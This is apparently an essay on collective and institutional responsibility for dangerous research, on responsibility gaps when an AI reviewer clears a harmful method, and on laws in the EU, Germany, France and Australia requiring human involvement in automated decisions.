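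Being responsible takes more than being an agent. In List and Pettit's account, an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a significant choice, can judge what is at stake, and controls what it does. Judging what is at stake requires telling right from wrong as well as having the facts. A journal deciding whether to print a method for altering a virus seems to meet all three conditions, because lives may depend on the choice, the journal has expert reviewers and an ethics policy, and it can refuse the paper. The US patent office fails the third condition when a defence agency demands a secrecy order, because it cannot refuse, though the government as a whole might meet all three.

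### A committee that disagrees with its members

Suppose a committee of three people, A, B and C, decides whether to release inventions. Its rule is to restrict an invention if misuse is likely and restriction would prevent that misuse, and otherwise to release it. The members answer as follows.

| | Is misuse likely? | Would restriction prevent it? | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
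| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes only on the third question, it releases the invention by two to one. But it then has trouble justifying the release. Most members think misuse is likely, and most think restriction would prevent it, so by its own rule the committee should have restricted the invention. To avoid this, the committee could vote on the first two questions and use its rule to answer the third, which List calls a premise-based procedure. It would then restrict the invention and could explain why, although two of its three members disagree with the decision.

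Adding a third condition to the rule can produce a decision that every member rejects. Suppose the committee restricts an invention only if misuse is likely, restriction would work, and science could bear the loss. A thinks science could not bear the loss, B still doubts that restriction would work, and C still doubts that misuse is likely, but each accepts the other two conditions. Each member deciding alone would release the invention. Yet each condition has a two-to-one majority, so the committee restricts it. Similarly, in List's own example, three judges each think a defendant is not liable for breach of contract, but the court finds him liable.

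Better voting rules cannot remove the problem entirely. List reports a general result that a democratic group cannot always follow the majority on each of several logically connected questions and keep its views consistent. The conflict need not be rare. If A, B and C each answered the two original questions by tossing a coin, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9%, would produce the conflict. If each were instead 70% likely to say yes to each question, the figure would be about 13%.

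The example counters Anthony Quinton's 1975 objection to group agents, that talk of a group's beliefs is only a metaphor. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are. List accepts that Quinton may be right about the working class, which has no procedure for reaching a collective decision. But the committee's view that an invention should stay restricted cannot be shorthand for what most of its members think.

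The committee may still not deserve blame when things go wrong. Suppose the original two-question committee restricts an invention that turns out to be needed for a treatment, and patients die waiting for it. B opposed the restriction but could have prevented it. If B had said that misuse was unlikely, only A would have said it was likely, and the committee would have released the invention. C could have prevented the restriction in the same way. But both would have had to lie, and it is hard to blame people for an honest answer that they reached with care.

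Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers are too quick to find a shortage of individual responsibility in cases like these. They have a point here, because A, B and C knew the rule and how it would combine their answers. If one of them estimated the risk carelessly, we can blame that person. If all three were careful and the rule was sensible, the patients' deaths look more like the stampede, and the committee did nothing wrong either. The institution itself is most plausibly to blame when the fault is in how it works. For example, it might allow ten minutes for each case or never check whether past restrictions did any good, although no member chose these habits or could change them alone. The ferry company seems to have been at fault in this way.

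### Can an organisation be sorry?

One objection is that organisations have no feelings. Alrawashdeh argued that a computer cannot be responsible because it cannot feel, and by the same reasoning no company or government department could be responsible either. List accepts that organisations are not conscious, although their members are. His conditions for responsibility require only that an organisation can form judgements about right and wrong and act on them, which it can do through a compliance department or an ethics committee. It can also do much of what guilt leads people to do, such as admit a mistake, pay the victims and change its procedures.

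Victims who want the culprit to be sorry would still get only an apology from a spokesperson, who may have joined after the decision was made. Punishment is also difficult. List suggests fines or limits on an organisation's licence to operate, which could hurt a private laboratory, but taxpayers would bear a fine on a government office, and they may include the victims. An organisation's lack of feeling makes punishment easier in one respect. List argues that organisations have no rights for their own sake, because nothing matters to them in the way it matters to a person or an animal. A government that closed a reckless institute might therefore wrong its staff, but not the institute itself.

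The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises two further worries, that blaming a group may weaken individual responsibility and that it may be unjust to members who did no harm. List replies that a group's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility and does not replace it. People remain responsible for the parts they knowingly and willingly played, whether they carried out the decision, authorised it or designed the organisation that made it. At a journal, these might be the editor who accepted the paper, the publisher who approved the security policy, and whoever decided that a single reviewer was enough. This is a good reply in principle, but in practice everybody may be satisfied once the organisation apologises and pays, before anyone has asked which individuals were responsible.

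Other critics insist that only people act. A committee cannot restrict anything unless its members vote and somebody sends the letter. List compares this with the way a person cannot act without a brain and muscles, though we blame the person and not the visual cortex. The comparison explains how an organisation could act through its members, but it is less helpful about the members themselves, who can resign or refuse to sign. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with an account, drawn from the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which individuals align their intentions with one another. If that account is enough to explain what institutions do, we may not need group agents.

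### Joint responsibility

The philosopher Seumas Miller explains institutional responsibility in terms of people alone, and he applies his account to dangerous research. His chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's collection starts from joint action, in which several people each do their part towards a shared end that none of them could reach alone. In an institution, joint actions combine into larger ones. The members of an army's mortar squad act together, as do its pilots and its infantry, and these teams' actions together form a larger joint action aimed at defeating the enemy. The review of a dangerous paper could have the same structure, with one team sorting submissions, another assessing the risks and a third deciding whether to publish. A screener would then be taking part in the decision even if they had never met the editors.

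For Miller, collective responsibility is responsibility that each of these people has jointly with the others. If five men each stab a sixth once and he dies, each is fully responsible for the death, even though no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. But someone who makes a tiny contribution to a huge project over many years, as many scientists did in mapping the human genome, may have only a minimal share of the responsibility.

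Miller thinks scientists have a joint duty not to foreseeably give others the means to do great harm, though other moral considerations can outweigh it. If somebody else turns their research into a weapon, the scientists may be less responsible for the deaths than the attacker, but they can still be partly responsible. In many such cases, he says, they are jointly responsible for failing to take adequate precautions.

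Miller also allows that people may bear no responsibility for a foreseeable harm that was unlikely, lay far in the future and depended on the choices of many others. This exception could excuse too much, because even a tiny added risk can be enough reason to restrict an invention if the possible damage is large, as the first section's example showed. If an attack came 30 years later and depended on many other people's choices, the exception might clear the people who had shared such an invention. Miller could answer that they were still responsible for the missing precautions, which seems the better description of what they did wrong.

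Joint responsibility fits the release committee well, because A, B and C shared the aim of reaching a decision by their rule. It fits less well when the people never worked together. Suppose an official in 1990 wrote a rule exempting a harmless field from review and then retired. Clerks with no power to change the rule applied it until 2030, when a paper from that field led to an attack. The official could not have foreseen what the field would become, and the clerks did what their job required. But the office existed for all 40 years and could have revised the rule at any time. Such cases are the best reason to keep institutional responsibility alongside Miller's joint responsibility.

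Miller is also wary of trusting institutions to restrain themselves. A company may run a risky experiment because it expects a less scrupulous rival to do so anyway, and universities compete for status in much the same way. Governments compete with one another, so they may regulate their own laboratories too lightly. On restricting publication, he finds it "by no means obvious who the ultimate decision-maker ought to be".

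### Committees that hand the question back

Germany relies on advisory committees. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 committees or similar bodies that consider the ethics of security-relevant research for more than 300 institutions. Surveys found that these committees considered at least 124 such cases between 2016 and 2023 and gave an outright negative opinion on nine. That is about one case per committee in eight years, so most members have had little practice, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert warn that institutions often lose the expertise they do gain. In the preface, the heads of the two organisations behind the report leave the decision for or against a project to individual researchers. By List and Pettit's third condition, a German committee could be responsible for bad advice but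 not for the project itself, which it cannot stop.

Committees often depend on researchers for the advice they then give those same researchers. In *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results*, Heinrichs and Aslan (2025) describe how a committee shifts part of its responsibility back to researchers when it asks them to assess how others could misuse their project, or to plan how to reduce the risk. Researchers may resent this, but Heinrichs and Aslan report two arguments in its favour. The researchers are usually the best source a committee has, and the request ensures that they at least try to take responsibility.

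Both arguments are reasonable as long as the committee examines what it receives. Otherwise, the committee may approve the project because the researcher rated the risk as low, while the researcher goes ahead because the committee approved. Suppose each of them, working independently, would overlook one serious danger in five. Together they would overlook only one in 25. If the committee just files the researcher's assessment, they would still overlook one in five, but the file would make it look as though two parties had checked.

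When regulators or scientists fail to do their part, the other group's duties may grow. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* describes an ideal in which regulators assess how people might use research and scientists concentrate on producing it. This can be efficient, but only if both groups do their share. If regulators do not make the assessments, scientists can no longer excuse themselves by saying that this is somebody else's job. A committee that receives a careless assessment should not be able to use that excuse either.

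If everyone has taken proper care and somebody misuses the research anyway, Heinrichs and Aslan think the only remaining responsibility is to show agent regret. Bernard Williams used this term for what a lorry driver feels after killing a child through no fault of his own, which differs from what a bystander feels. A researcher or an individual committee member can feel it. If List is right about consciousness, the committee as a body cannot, although it can publicly express regret and review how it works.

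### When software does the reasoning

Suppose A, B and C are three AI models, and a program combines their answers. The office can still restrict an invention that each model would have released if asked for its own verdict. But no person has judged even whether misuse is likely. Miller's account is harder to apply here, because the people involved only chose the models, wrote the rule and agreed to accept the results.

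In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) thinks organisations and AI systems have more in common than we usually notice. He suggests that an organisation is already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, so he applies the same tests to both. An AI system could in principle pass them, though he did not think any system of the time did. One difference is that people make up an organisation but usually only build and start an AI system.

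List borrows Pettit's word "conversable" for an agent we can challenge with reasons and that can give reasons back. A company with a working ethics committee is conversable, unlike a hurricane. List concedes that an organisation may be conversable only because its members are, but thinks this does not matter as long as somebody can reason with the organisation as a whole. It does matter once software replaces the members, because an inventor with a good objection needs to reach someone, or something, that can change the office's decision in response. If the remaining staff can only read out a score, the office still controls the outcome, because it could switch the program off, but it can no longer judge what is at stake.

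It would be perverse for an office to escape responsibility by making itself unable to reason. We don't excuse drunk drivers because they were too drunk to drive safely, and an office can likewise be held responsible for giving up its own judgement. List would rather prevent the situation, and proposes that regulators let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. An AI system in these settings would have to meet the same standard, or its legal representatives would have to take full responsibility for what it did, backed where necessary by money or insurance. He wants to stop companies from escaping punishment by blaming an algorithm.

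*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI systems to be moral agents is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that the alternative, an agreement that transfers liability, can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only where we already have independent grounds for holding the group responsible. An office that signed such an agreement for its release software would have to pay if the software cleared a poison for release. Whether the office also deserved blame would depend on what it had done, such as whether it had tested the software on known poisons before relying on it.

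Philosophers have only begun to discuss organisations that are part human and part machine. The programme for the University of Oxford's conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent made up of people and AI can be blameworthy. For an office that reviews inventions, the answer would depend largely on what its people still do. The office can still give reasons and respond to them if ten specialists question the software's estimates and sometimes overrule it, but not if one clerk forwards the software's verdicts in letters that carry the office's name.

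## If a machine decides and disaster follows, who is responsible?

Imagine a chemistry laboratory where AI agents develop cheaper ways to make pesticides. They produce 3,000 methods a year, ten times as many as the staff could read, so the director buys an AI reviewer from a software company and lets it publish every method it judges safe. About 30 of the 3,000 could be used to do serious harm, and the company warns in its manual that the reviewer misses 2% of such methods. In its second year, the reviewer clears one of these dangerous methods, which nobody at the laboratory has read, with a note that the product is harmless to people. A stranger changes the last step to make a poison and kills 40 people.

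The stranger who poisoned the victims is a murderer, whatever we decide about the laboratory. But his guilt does not excuse anyone else. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. We still have to ask who is responsible for releasing the method.

### Could the AI reviewer be to blame?

The answer depends partly on what "responsible" means. Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, distinguishes six senses of the word and asks in which of them a computer could be responsible for a decision. The reviewer was responsible in the sense that it helped cause the deaths, and also in the sense that its job was to prevent them, but a faulty smoke alarm could be responsible in both of those senses too.

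Moral responsibility requires more than causing harm. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) lists the capacity to act as an agent alongside the usual conditions of causation, control and knowledge. Many philosophers would add that the agent must be a fitting target of blame.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) grades agency by what a system can do. The lowest grade is close to List and Pettit's basic idea of an agent, and even a robot that sorts objects into a bucket can reach it. More advanced agents also follow rules, and some do so under an authority that can stop them. A responsible agent can understand criticism and either change its conduct or defend it on principle. The AI reviewer easily follows rules under supervision. If told that its verdict was wrong, it would write an apology or a defence, so it would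 appear to be a responsible agent too.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) argues that such appearances are misleading. She argues that acting, as opposed to merely behaving, requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and that existing AI systems have none. She also finds that they lack moral understanding. If she is right, the reviewer neither knew that the method was dangerous nor chose to ignore the danger, so it fails the conditions of knowledge and control as well as the condition of agency.

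In *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026), a podcast interview recorded in November 2025, Semler still thought that no existing system was close to being a moral agent. Models have improved a great deal since then, but skill at solving problems would not by itself show that a system has beliefs. Semler suggests looking for evidence of beliefs in a system's internal representations and testing whether it can reliably identify the morally important features of a situation.

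Philosophers also disagree about whether a moral agent must be conscious. Alrawashdeh thinks so, because he believes nobody can grasp moral reasons without feeling. Semler disagrees, and uses a well-known thought experiment about a "zombie" that is exactly like a person except that it experiences nothing. Semler thinks the zombie would still be a moral agent, because it could notice that a method might kill people, weigh this against the benefits, understand its obligations and decide. If Alrawashdeh is right, no improvement in reasoning could make the reviewer responsible, whereas on Semler's view engineers could in principle build a reviewer that was.

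Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for their acts. A future reviewer might belong only to the first group. It could then wrong the 40 victims without being blameworthy, which would be a real gap in responsibility.

The last condition is being a fitting target of blame. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment must make it suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity, and if we would feel we had seriously wronged it on learning it was innocent. The laboratory could delete the reviewer, but the victims' families would probably not see that as justice.

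The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this objection. One possible reason to punish the reviewer is that retraining it could stop it from clearing similar methods, but that seems closer to repairing a machine than to punishing a wrongdoer. Porter thinks a future system that showed genuine concern for others might bear a small share of moral responsibility, though she agrees that no current system qualifies.

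### How a responsibility gap could open

If the reviewer is not to blame, we would normally hold the people who made or used it responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this can be unfair when the machine learns. He starts from the familiar premise that responsibility requires knowledge and control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user by supplying a manual. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect it.

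Matthias's second premise is that learning machines break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. Engineers cannot remove all such mistakes, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Finally, Matthias thinks society will not give up these machines. He concludes that it will face more and more harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

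Sparrow applies similar reasoning to war crimes. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He adds the moral premise that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if typically nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, we owe even our enemies that much respect, and their relatives have a right to know who killed them and why.

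Sparrow then rules out each candidate. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk. Even if they did not, the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its choices come from them, just as parents stop being responsible for children who have left home. The officer who launched it would be responsible if it were merely inaccurate, like long-range artillery, but not if it really chose its own targets. The aircraft cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

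Sparrow's argument fits the laboratory case quite well. The software company gave a warning, the director could not have predicted the verdict, and nobody can punish the reviewer. We surely owe the poisoner's victims at least as much respect as we owe enemy soldiers. By his reasoning, the director should never have let the reviewer decide.

But the director had more knowledge and control than the argument implies. She could have worked out how likely the reviewer was to miss a dangerous method, even though she could not have known which one. With 30 dangerous methods a year and a 2% chance of missing each, the chance of publishing at least one is about 45% a year. Matthias anticipates this reply and says that statistics about how often lifts fail do not help settle who is responsible, because they cannot rule out a mistake. He may be right about responsibility for the particular mistake,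 but the director chose to accept a 45% chance of publishing a dangerous method every year, and we can ask her to defend that choice.

Nyholm makes the related point that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random cannot escape responsibility by saying its behaviour was unpredictable. He thinks a machine threatens human responsibility only if it is an agent in some substantial sense. This is a problem for Sparrow. If Semler is right that current systems are not agents at all, the reviewer did not really choose anything, and the director looks more like the officer who fires artillery.

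### A team with an absent leader

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that learning machines create a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice with several parts. We can attribute an act to somebody, ask them for their reasons, or hold them to account. When one of these is impossible, the others may still be available.

Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, agrees that there is no gap in blame but finds gaps in accountability and in "active responsibility" (roughly, making sure beforehand that no harm occurs). The laboratory seems to have both gaps. We can criticise the director, but nobody can explain why the reviewer classed the method as harmless, and before the disaster nobody thought it was their job to catch its mistakes.

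Nyholm thinks many worries about responsibility gaps come from picturing the machine as acting alone. He would treat it as a subordinate in a team led by people, who start its work, supervise it and can stop it. When it does harm, then, we should ask what those people did in those roles.

Google and Tesla answered this question differently after accidents in 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility. When a Tesla driver died after the car's autopilot failed to detect a lorry, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Yet both companies promised to improve their cars, so each evidently had some control over how its cars drove.

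Likewise, the laboratory's supplier can update the reviewer and the director can switch it off, so on Nyholm's view they lead the team together. In practice nobody was really leading it, since the director never looked at what the reviewer published. That is a poor excuse, because a manager who never checks a subordinate's work is usually more to blame when that work goes wrong.

### When the choice to delegate is careless

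Another answer is that responsibility comes from the decision to use the machine. Porter argues that people who delegate a task to an autonomous system remain responsible for what it does, even if they could not control or foresee the particular harm. On this view, the director who put the reviewer to work is responsible, and so are the people who designed and approved it for that purpose.

Porter does not think all of them automatically deserve blame. They do if they were negligent, left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or had a purpose that did not justify that risk. The director's motives therefore matter. Some risk might be acceptable if she wanted to help poor farmers protect their crops, but hardly any would be if she only wanted her laboratory to publish more than its rivals.

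People can also be careless after they decide to delegate. Kuflik says they may defer to a computer more expert than they are, but cannot give up what he calls background oversight. They must check from time to time that the computer is still doing what they authorised it to do, and be ready to withdraw its authority.

If the laboratory's staff had read a random 5% of the year's methods, they would have had only a 5% chance of reading the fatal one. Their sample of 150 methods would have included only one or two dangerous ones, too few to measure how many the reviewer misses. A better test would be to slip 100 methods that experts know to be dangerous into the reviewer's queue every month, without letting it publish them. If the manual is accurate, the reviewer should clear about two of them. If it clears ten, the director should stop using it. A director who never ran any test like this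 would be at fault even if her original decision was reasonable.

Tracing harm to a person's decision is less useful when nobody was careless. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant. An AI that is more accurate than he is classifies it as benign. The radiologist has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. We can trace the death to his decision to trust the AI, but that decision was sensible given what he knew.

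Luck also makes it harder to assign blame. Suppose a second laboratory uses the same reviewer just as carelessly, but nobody misuses its methods. If the fault lies in the choice to delegate, both directors are equally at fault, although only one has to face 40 grieving families. We should probably accept this and criticise the lucky director too, which would also be the best way to prevent the next disaster.

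### If the machine lowers the risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's responsibility gap but accept a different one. They compare an autonomous weapon with a learner driver. An instructor who hands over the keys and walks away is negligent, even if the learner has some skill. Likewise, people who give a lethal task to a machine that is not competent to do it are responsible for the deaths.

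Simpson and Müller think, however, that a death can be nobody's fault if the machine is reliable enough. They compare this with a bridge, which morality and the law require engineers to build to withstand certain conditions. These need not include a flood that comes once in 300 years. If the engineers do their work properly and such a flood destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

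How reliable a weapon must be depends on who bears the risk as well as on how many deaths are expected overall. Simpson and Müller borrow an example in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, by cutting the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raising it for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller find the second policy objectionable because it makes a million people less safe for the benefit of the others. They would therefore allow autonomous weapons only if civilians on the other side were safer than they would be with human soldiers fighting. The makers would also have to reduce the remaining risk as far as technology allows.

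The laboratory might fail this test even though its AI reviewer is more accurate than people. Suppose that, before the AI agents arrived, the staff reviewed three dangerous methods a year and missed one in ten. They would have published about three dangerous methods in a decade. The AI reviewer misses only one in 50, but it sees 30 dangerous methods a year, so it would publish about six in a decade, doubling the risk to the public. The director might reply that the additional methods also make people safer, perhaps by preventing famine. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, this defense would work only if the people exposed to the poison were among those who gained.

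If the laboratory had kept to 300 methods a year, the reviewer would have cut the risk to a fifth of what it was with human readers. If its makers had also made it as safe as they could, Simpson and Müller would presumably say that only the poisoner was to blame for the disaster. Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps because they spare people from tragic choices, whereas Simpson and Müller accept this one because the people at risk are safer with the machine. Simpson and Müller's reason is more convincing because the potential victims could accept it themselves.

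### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Even if nobody else is to blame, the victims' families might still want somebody to explain what happened. Kiener argues that a great many people would owe them an answer, so there would be no gap in responsibility. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, whether or not they were at fault.

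Kiener's main example is Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to hear from the driver what happened, what precautions he took, and that he takes their loss seriously. He would insult them if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason still applies after we fail to act on it. A father who should take his children to the beach today but cannot has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver can no longer protect the child, so the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents.

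In the laboratory, the director, the engineers who trained the reviewer and the testers who measured its accuracy all helped cause the release and had a duty to guard against misuse. Kiener holds that even a tiny contribution makes a person answerable, though the duty to answer may be weaker. He makes an exception for backups that were never used. Suppose the university had a safety committee that would have approved the method if the reviewer had referred it. The committee may have poor judgement, but it would not be answerable for this release because it did nothing to cause it.

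Some philosophers set a stricter standard for answerability. Kiener reports that David Shoemaker regards people as answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which excludes the lorry driver. By that standard, the director would not have to answer for the content of a method she had never read, but she would have to answer for her own judgement in trusting the reviewer, which may matter more to the families.

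Kiener accepts that having so many answerable people causes practical difficulties. If fifty people each say truthfully that they did their part with care, the families may still not know what went wrong. He does not require a detailed explanation, and thinks a plainly faultless driver could simply say that he did his best and failed. That seems adequate for a road accident that everyone understands, but less so for the laboratory, where the families would want to know why a program classified the method as harmless.

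Somebody could take responsibility in advance, which would avoid having many people who each have only a partial answer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The laboratory's director could have signed a statement accepting the same responsibility for the reviewer before switching it on.

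Kiener has criticised their proposal, in which the volunteer becomes liable for the harm. In a 2025 book about a puzzle based on the lorry driver, Kiener explores the idea that taking responsibility is a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another just by declaring it. Consent is a familiar example, since a patient who consents to an operation makes it permissible for the surgeon to perform it. By taking responsibility, the director could likewise give the families a right to demand answers from her. Lang and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine, but they would have doctors, hospitals and software companies share the burden.

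Under these proposals, the families would at least know whom to ask. A director who knew she would have to face them might also test the reviewer more carefully. But volunteering cannot make a person guilty of something she could not prevent, and punishing her for it would still be unfair, as Sparrow warned about officers. Companies could also abuse the arrangement by paying somebody to take the blame. It would be more credible if the volunteer could switch the reviewer off and had enough staff to check its work.

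### What contracts, insurance and law can arrange

Compensation is the easiest part to arrange, because it does not require anyone to be at fault. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Nyholm describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to do this for self-driving cars. They argue that everyone who uses such a car creates the same risk, and only luck determines whose car kills somebody, so all users should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance.

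Laboratories could share the cost of disasters through insurance. If 1,000 of them used AI reviewers, and a release led to a disaster requiring $200 million in compensation once every ten years, each would owe about $20,000 a year. Victims' families would get their money without having to prove that anybody was careless. But if careful and careless laboratories paid the same premium, insurance would give them little reason to be careful. Insurers could charge less to laboratories that test their reviewers, though disasters are so rare that a fair discount would be hard to calculate. A poison or virus that killed thousands would probably cost more than private insurers could pay, so the government would have to cover the rest.

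Simpson and Müller agree that a company can owe compensation without deserving blame. They give the example of a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. If the drug is valuable enough overall, the company may be right to sell it, but it may still owe something to the patients it harms.

Contracts and law can cover only part of a duty to explain. A contract could require the software company to keep each version of the reviewer and a record of what it read and wrote, and to give both to investigators. The law could give victims' families a right to see the results and to question a named person. These measures would help with the accountability gap Khomkhunsorn describes.

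But a contract cannot supply reasons for a decision if nobody had any. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument that a machine can at best describe what caused its output, and cannot justify it morally. The director could explain why she trusted the reviewer, but she could not honestly give the laboratory's reasons for thinking the method safe, because nobody there had considered whether it was.

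Blame is the hardest to arrange. The software company could sign a contract accepting "full responsibility" for the reviewer's mistakes, but this would transfer only the cost. If the director had ignored signs that the reviewer was failing, the contract would not make her any less at fault. Compensation would not satisfy everyone either. Nyholm mentions Danaher's earlier worry about a "retribution gap", in which people badly want to punish somebody for what a robot did but can find no suitable person. The laboratory's case is less extreme because, if the police catch the poisoner, the families can direct much of their anger at him.

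Contracts and laws can still affect who will deserve blame by giving people duties before anything goes wrong. Suppose the university had required the director to test the reviewer with known dangerous methods every month, and had given her the time and staff to do it. If she skipped tests that would have shown the reviewer was clearing 10% of dangerous methods, the families could fairly blame her for leaving it switched on. If she ran the tests properly and the results were good, the families would have much less reason to blame her. They could then ask whether the university should have allowed a 2% miss rate.

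## Does requiring human approval keep the decision in human hands?

The laboratory director in the last section let an AI reviewer publish methods that nobody had read. She could instead have required a person to approve each release. Lawmakers in several countries have written such rules for automated decisions, mostly with loans, taxes and welfare payments in mind. The rules differ in how much a person must do before a decision counts as human, and few would apply to a dangerous invention.

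### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company might try to avoid the rule by having software recommend a decision and an employee approve it.

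The EU's highest court made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighted the facts behind her score, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself a decision, because banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. Article 22 therefore prohibited it unless an exception applied. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, since SCHUFA would not have counted as making it and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

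The test therefore depends on how people use the software's answer. The law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about the banks' behaviour, and such findings may be hard to obtain. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, cite a commentator who fears that the ruling weakens protection because people may struggle to show how much influence a human had.

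Article 22 would seldom apply to a decision to restrict an invention, because it protects individuals from automated judgements about themselves, and a program that scores a manuscript evaluates a method. It could apply to vetting people who request access, however. IBBIS, for example, decides who may read the withheld DNA-screening data. If a European body like it used software to score each applicant's trustworthiness and almost always followed the score, a court might well treat that score as a decision about the applicant.

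The European Commission has proposed relaxing the rule. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wants to replace the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states left this proposal out.

### Discretion and explanation

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if another law permits it and officials have neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that few authorities have used this provision so far, mainly for matters like vehicle registration and broadcasting fees. A discretionary decision made entirely by software would be unlawful and possibly void.

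The section might not always require a person to decide whether an invention is too dangerous to share. Some German laws use a vague standard, such as the "prevailing public interest", and let courts check whether officials applied it correctly. In legal theory such a standard has one right answer, so officials have no discretion. Some scholars argue that algorithms cannot apply these standards either, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support in the section's legislative history for extending the ban beyond discretionary decisions.

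Section 35a's ban on automating discretion would not apply to a secrecy order on a patent application, because the Act does not cover proceedings at the German patent office. It could apply when an ordinary federal agency decides whether to license the export of a dangerous method. Bavaria's 2022 law has no such ban, but it requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to offer people advice and a hearing by non-digital means.

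French law puts more weight on whether officials can explain what the software did. In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council considered a law that let officials base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. Opponents argued that officials would give up their own judgement, and that nobody would know the rules if an algorithm could rewrite them. The Council upheld the law because the algorithm could only apply criteria that the authority had set in advance. The authority must also be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in terms they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case, so it may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. Lanna (2026), in *France*, lists full explanation and full control among the conditions that apply today.

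A large AI model normally changes only when its developer updates it, so it might escape the rule on self-revision. The duty to explain would be a greater obstacle, since even developers often cannot say why their model gave a particular answer. The Council added a condition that matters even more for secrecy. Officials may not rely on an algorithm alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret, such as a defence secret. An office that kept its list of sensitive technologies confidential, as the US government does, would fail this condition. However, the French limits belong to data protection law, so the French government could argue that they do not cover software that assesses inventions.

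### Does a decision need a mind?

An Australian tax dispute raised the question of whether a decision exists if nobody has thought about it. Mr Pintarich owed about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest that he wanted the tax office to cancel. An officer typed some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without checking it. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43, which it called a payout figure. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid, and the office then demanded the rest of the interest.

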